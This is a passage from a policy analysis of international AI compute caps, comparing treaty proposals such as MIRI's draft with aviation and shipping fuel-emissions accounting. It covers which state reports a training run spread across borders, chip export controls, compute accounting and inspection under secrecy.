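**Few large users.** Nobody tries to trace imported electricity to each of the millions of households and firms that use it, but only a few companies can afford a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The customer rule is therefore much more practical for compute than for cargo, where the secretariat warned that collecting data on owners could be costly. However, if A has only one large developer, publishing A's total would reveal that developer's own figure, which is a trade secret. Inventories handle this by merging confidential entries, but a merged entry can't be used to check a per-run cap, so inspectors would need access to unpublished figures.

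A tonne of CO2 does the same damage whether it comes from one power station or from three. The harm depends on the world total, so any rule that counts each tonne once will work. The reason for capping a training run is that one very large model may be dangerous in a way that three models a third of its size are not. Electricity accounting is therefore a good guide to national compute budgets, but nobody has needed it to identify when separate amounts, such as 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, are parts of a single training run.

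## Who would answer for compute that no state reports

A training run can go unreported even when several states have a claim to it. In the five-country example, each government could leave the report to one of the others. The developer's home country may not have joined the agreement, or the run may take place in a military data centre that its government won't discuss. Published proposals for international limits cover chip tracking at length but include much less about who would answer for unreported runs.

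### What the proposals say about reporting

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, four of which set a limit on training compute. The other four concentrate on verification and leave governments to set the limit. The strictest limit is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superhuman AI. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips and their supply. *Keep the Future Human* and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) would allow training runs a thousand times as large as MIRI's draft would.

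| Proposal | Limit on one run | Who reports or needs permission | Runs across borders | Non-members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ FLOP | Member states, for runs above 10²² FLOP | Each member answers for entities in its jurisdiction, with no lead state | No new chips, but may rent monitored ones |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | Chip operators, who need licences from a national regulator or treaty body | Licences count each chip's work, and joint checks add up the run | Export controls, refusal of licences |
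| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Developers and operators, above 10²⁵ FLOP, if the host country requires it | Each host can demand the model's total | No chip or cloud restrictions listed |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Developers, who need a licence above 10²⁵ FLOP | Outside the comparison | No chip or cloud restrictions listed |

The details for *A Narrow Path* and the last two entries on non-members come from Koopmanschap and Barten. Their comparison leaves out legal and sovereignty questions, so it has no category for runs that cross borders. This gap is common in the literature. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review that also proposes its own treaty with a compute threshold, examines risk thresholds, regulations, types of agreement, scientific consensus, standards, auditing, verification and incentives, but not how to assign a run to a country.

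MIRI's draft never defines "jurisdiction". If the word covers a company's work abroad, the developer's country, A, has to report the example run. If it covers only activity on a state's territory, the duty falls on C, D and E. The draft comes closest to settling the matter in its rules on banned research, where the commentary describes a company in one country that hires someone in a second to operate chips in a third. Under that commentary, each of the three states has to stop its part. The article on training runs has no such commentary. Several states reporting the same run would do little harm under a cap, but the draft doesn't specify which state has to supply the total.

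*Keep the Future Human* makes "jurisdictions in which large-scale AI training takes place" responsible for requiring reports. This resembles the site rule, except that each report covers all the compute used for the model. C, D and E could each demand the full figure of 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. But if none of them had passed such a law, A would have no duty under this wording to ask for it, even though the developer is based there.

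Under the licensing plan of Al Ramiah and colleagues, each chip would be licensed for a set number of operations and need a new licence once it had used them up. Whoever issued the licences would have authority over the chip, wherever it was. The plan does not specify whether the issuer would be a national regulator or a treaty body. Chips in C and D might therefore have different licensing authorities, which would have to share records to recognise that the chips were used in the same run.

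### A separate line outside the national budgets

Governments could copy the memo item. Suppose they assign compute to the customer's country, A, which hasn't joined the agreement and has no budget. C, D and E would then list 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a separate line that doesn't count against any country's budget.

This would probably fail the same way as the fuel entry. C could host ten such runs, collect the rent and still have its whole budget for domestic users. Each government would also gain by classifying doubtful jobs as foreign.

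The best reply is that compute on a separate line can be left out of the budgets and still be subject to a per-run cap. The line would then help inspectors. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, lets others verify it, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a forbidden run.

Suppose a country has 10,000 registered H100 chips, which provide 87.6 million chip-hours a year. Verified reports account for 97 per cent of those hours, leaving 2.6 million unexplained. Even at the chips' top 16-bit speed, the unexplained hours could produce only 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The country has therefore shown that no run above 10²⁵ FLOP took place entirely within them. To rule out such a run above MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, it would have to explain all but 0.3 per cent of its chip-hours.

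Three countries, each with a remainder that size, could together have produced 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Someone would still have to add up their separate lines, which no one ever had to do with national fuel inventories for compliance with a target.

### A default state

Governments could also rank the states connected to a run, so that if one state doesn't answer for it, the next must. CORSIA already uses such a ranking to determine which state supervises an airline.

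For a per-run cap, the developer's country could answer first, then the cloud company's country, then the host with the largest share of the work. If A hasn't joined, B answers for all 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. If B hasn't joined either, C does. Only one state at a time reports the run, so it isn't counted twice.

A state far down the list would probably have a duty it lacked the power to carry out. C can inspect its own data centre, but it can't order D and E to open theirs. Governments may also wait for one another to act, and a lenient state at the top of the list could accept responsibility for a run, check nothing and give the others an excuse not to check either.

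Hosts could deal with the waiting by refusing to start a large job until some state has accepted responsibility for it. The developer, which knows the whole plan and loses most from a delay, would then have to find that state. MIRI's draft has a similar rule for inspections, which requires chips to be switched off if nobody can verify what they are doing. A lenient state is harder to deal with, and the other connected states would need the right to see and challenge its evidence.

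Taiwan poses a different problem because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments don't recognise it as a state. MIRI's draft points to a precedent in nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, visit its facilities under a three-way agreement with the United States. A similar agreement could cover Taiwanese compute without settling Taiwan's status.

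### Refusing chips and market access

Port inspectors can enforce shipping rules even on ships from countries that never accepted those rules, because ships need ports. Developers similarly need chips and customers, so members of a compute agreement could deny chips and access to their customers to any developer whose compute goes unreported.

Under MIRI's draft, members would give 14 days' notice of every transfer of AI chips. The agreement's technical agency would normally approve transfers between members and refuse those to anyone else. The draft lets non-members rent chips in member countries, where inspectors can monitor the chips, and mentions a ban on renting as a possible later step. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would build on existing export controls and support an international AI agency.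 Only three of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include export controls on AI chips.

Refusing to supply chips works slowly against a country that already has a large stock, although AI chips typically last only a few years. It also becomes less effective once that country can make its own, and MIRI's draft acknowledges that China has an emerging supply chain. Like the EU's market test, refusing to buy the finished model applies only after training and misses models kept for internal use. The nuclear record is mixed too. The NPT has 191 parties, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons without joining, and North Korea did so after leaving.

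Chip suppliers, however, are far more concentrated than fuel suppliers ever were. A ship that couldn't buy fuel in one port could easily refuel in another. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, three companies dominate the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten think this supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. A country that wants the chips therefore has a strong reason to join and report. This makes refusal the most promising arrangement for non-members, as long as the main chip-making countries all take part.

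### What a delegation would need

Governments could instead have an international agency collect the reports, add up the compute used in each run and decide whether the run may go ahead. Belfield's agency and the oversight body in Al Ramiah and colleagues' plan are both modelled on the IAEA. An agency could solve the problem of the three sites because it would see all the figures. But Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol also gave international agencies the task of dealing with aviation and shipping emissions, without most of the provisions that would have made them act.

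| Term | Article 2.2 of the Kyoto Protocol | MIRI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | None | 10²⁴ FLOP per run |
| Date | None | Chip registers within 120 days, a review every three years |
| Decisions | By the existing rules of ICAO and the IMO | By consensus of the United States and China |
| If members can't agree | No rule | The existing limit stays |

The last row matters most. In the SBSTA, a government that wanted no allocation of emissions only had to prevent agreement, but under MIRI's draft, a government that wants larger training runs has to win agreement to raise the limit.

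Under the same voting rule, MIRI's draft requires consensus for special inspections of suspected sites, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own data centres. The rule could also keep the compute limit from being lowered as training methods improve. By the draft's estimate, the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen to a third each year. If that continued for three years, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that had previously needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The agency's head could lower the limit at once in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both governments approved it. The draft would also ban much of the research behind these improvements, which would slow them if the ban worked.

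### Would these terms have changed the outcome for fuel?

A numerical limit would mainly have made the failure visible. If the Kyoto Protocol had required the two agencies to hold emissions at the 1990 level of 632 million tonnes of CO2, governments would have seen emissions pass the limit and reach 1,002 million tonnes by 2005. The limit might not have led them to act, since the IMO's 2023 strategy has numerical goals for the whole shipping sector and IMO members still haven't adopted a carbon price.

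Deadlines for fuel rules have worked when governments had already agreed on the rule. The parties to MARPOL set the 2020 sulphur limit in 2008, and it took effect on time. Deadlines for reaching a decision have worked less well. The EU proposed a 2005 deadline for an allocation rule, but 2005 passed without a rule, and the IMO has twice put off its carbon price. A date in Article 2.2 would probably have made little difference without an automatic consequence for missing it.

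The IMO's adjournment in October 2025 passed by 57 votes to 49, so it would have failed if adjournment had required two thirds of those votes. The framework would then have gone to a vote that also required two thirds, which its supporters may not have had. A different voting rule also could not have stopped the United States from threatening sanctions.

The fallback is the term most likely to have made a difference. Suppose Article 2.2 had required Annex I countries to add emissions from the fuel they sold to their national totals from 2005 unless ICAO and the IMO had adopted binding limits. Countries with large ports would have had a strong reason to press for those limits. The EU's charge on foreign flights is the nearest thing to a test of this. ICAO's members agreed on CORSIA within four years of the EU's decision to suspend the charge, although CORSIA was much weaker.

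This counterfactual has two problems. First, developing countries had no Kyoto targets, so the fallback would have placed no burden on them, and they could have kept voting against measures in both agencies. Ships could also have bought fuel in those countries' ports. Second, and more fundamentally, the fallback would itself have needed an allocation rule, and there was no fallback partly because governments couldn't agree on such a rule in 1997.

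For compute, a fallback therefore has to hurt the governments most able to block a decision. Switching off chips that nobody can verify would do that, since the United States and China would have many chips to lose. For the same reason, they might never agree to it.

### Few companies and traceable chips

One objection to the comparison is that compute may never have a large unassigned category. Thousands of shipowners buy fuel in hundreds of ports, while a few companies own most AI chips. Scher and Thiergart write that concentrating compute reduces the number of governments whose participation is crucial.

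The ownership figures mostly support this. Of the 20.2 million leading AI chips, Epoch AI couldn't trace 4.5 million to a company, but it attributed 1.1 million of those to China. That leaves 3.4 million, or 17 per cent, spread among smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, which would leave around a million, or about 5 per cent of the total. That share is not far from the 3.3 per cent of the world's CO2 that comes from bunker fuels. Governments could tolerate a gap of that size in national budgets for some time.

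Unreported compute is a bigger problem for a per-run cap, because a single run may need only a tiny share of the world's chips. The table assumes H100s running for 90 days at 40 per cent of their top 16-bit speed. The cost is based on MIRI's 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 chips, and the last column counts every leading chip as an H100.

| Limit on one run | Chips needed to reach it | Cost of the chips | Share of leading chips |
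|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 | $10 million | 0.002% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,250 | $100 million | 0.02% |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 325,000 | $10 billion | 1.6% |

The objection is strong at a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP. Few organisations can spend $10 billion on chips, and a million untraced chips could support only about three runs of that size at once, even if one owner had them all. At MIRI's limit, many universities and medium-sized companies could afford the hardware, and the same million chips would be enough for about 3,000 runs. The unassigned category can therefore matter even if it is a small share of the world's compute. The argument from industry structure becomes weaker as training methods improve and governments have to lower the limit.

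### Compute as a security matter

The other objection is that experience with fuel makes reporting compute look easier than it would be. Airlines and shipowners accept independent verifiers, fuel receipts and public tracking signals, but governments may regard a large training run as closer to a weapons programme and resist similar checks.

Existing rules require little disclosure. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the EU, the United States and the UK have all relied on developers' own compute figures, with no independent technical check. An American order of October 2023 required developers and cloud companies to report large training runs and clusters, but the next administration revoked it in January 2025. MIRI's draft would require much more disclosure than these rules, and far more than a fuel receipt provides. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a government would have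 to give the agency supervised access to all the training code and data, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site would have to approve the run in writing.

The draft allows lighter physical access and more automated checks at sensitive sites, such as military data centres. Its commentary acknowledges that other members might see this as unfair. The exception could also create a new category of unreported compute, because each government has a reason to call its most important data centres sensitive. A mild form of this problem already exists with military fuel, where emissions compilers often can't get the figures and merge those they have with other entries.

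Supporters of inspections can point to arms control, where states have opened some of their most secret sites. The 2023 draft treaty by Miotti and Wasil takes some of its principles from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In a 1991 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to exchange data from missile tests, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. The IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with the help of over 1,400 cameras. These examples show that secrecy doesn't rule out verification, but the 1991 treaty took nine years of intermittent negotiation, and training methods can change a great deal in that time.

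Secrecy is also a bigger problem for a per-run cap than for a national budget. To check the budget, other governments need one total per country, which could include military runs without describing them. Checking the cap requires someone outside the country to see the size of each large run, including the secret ones.
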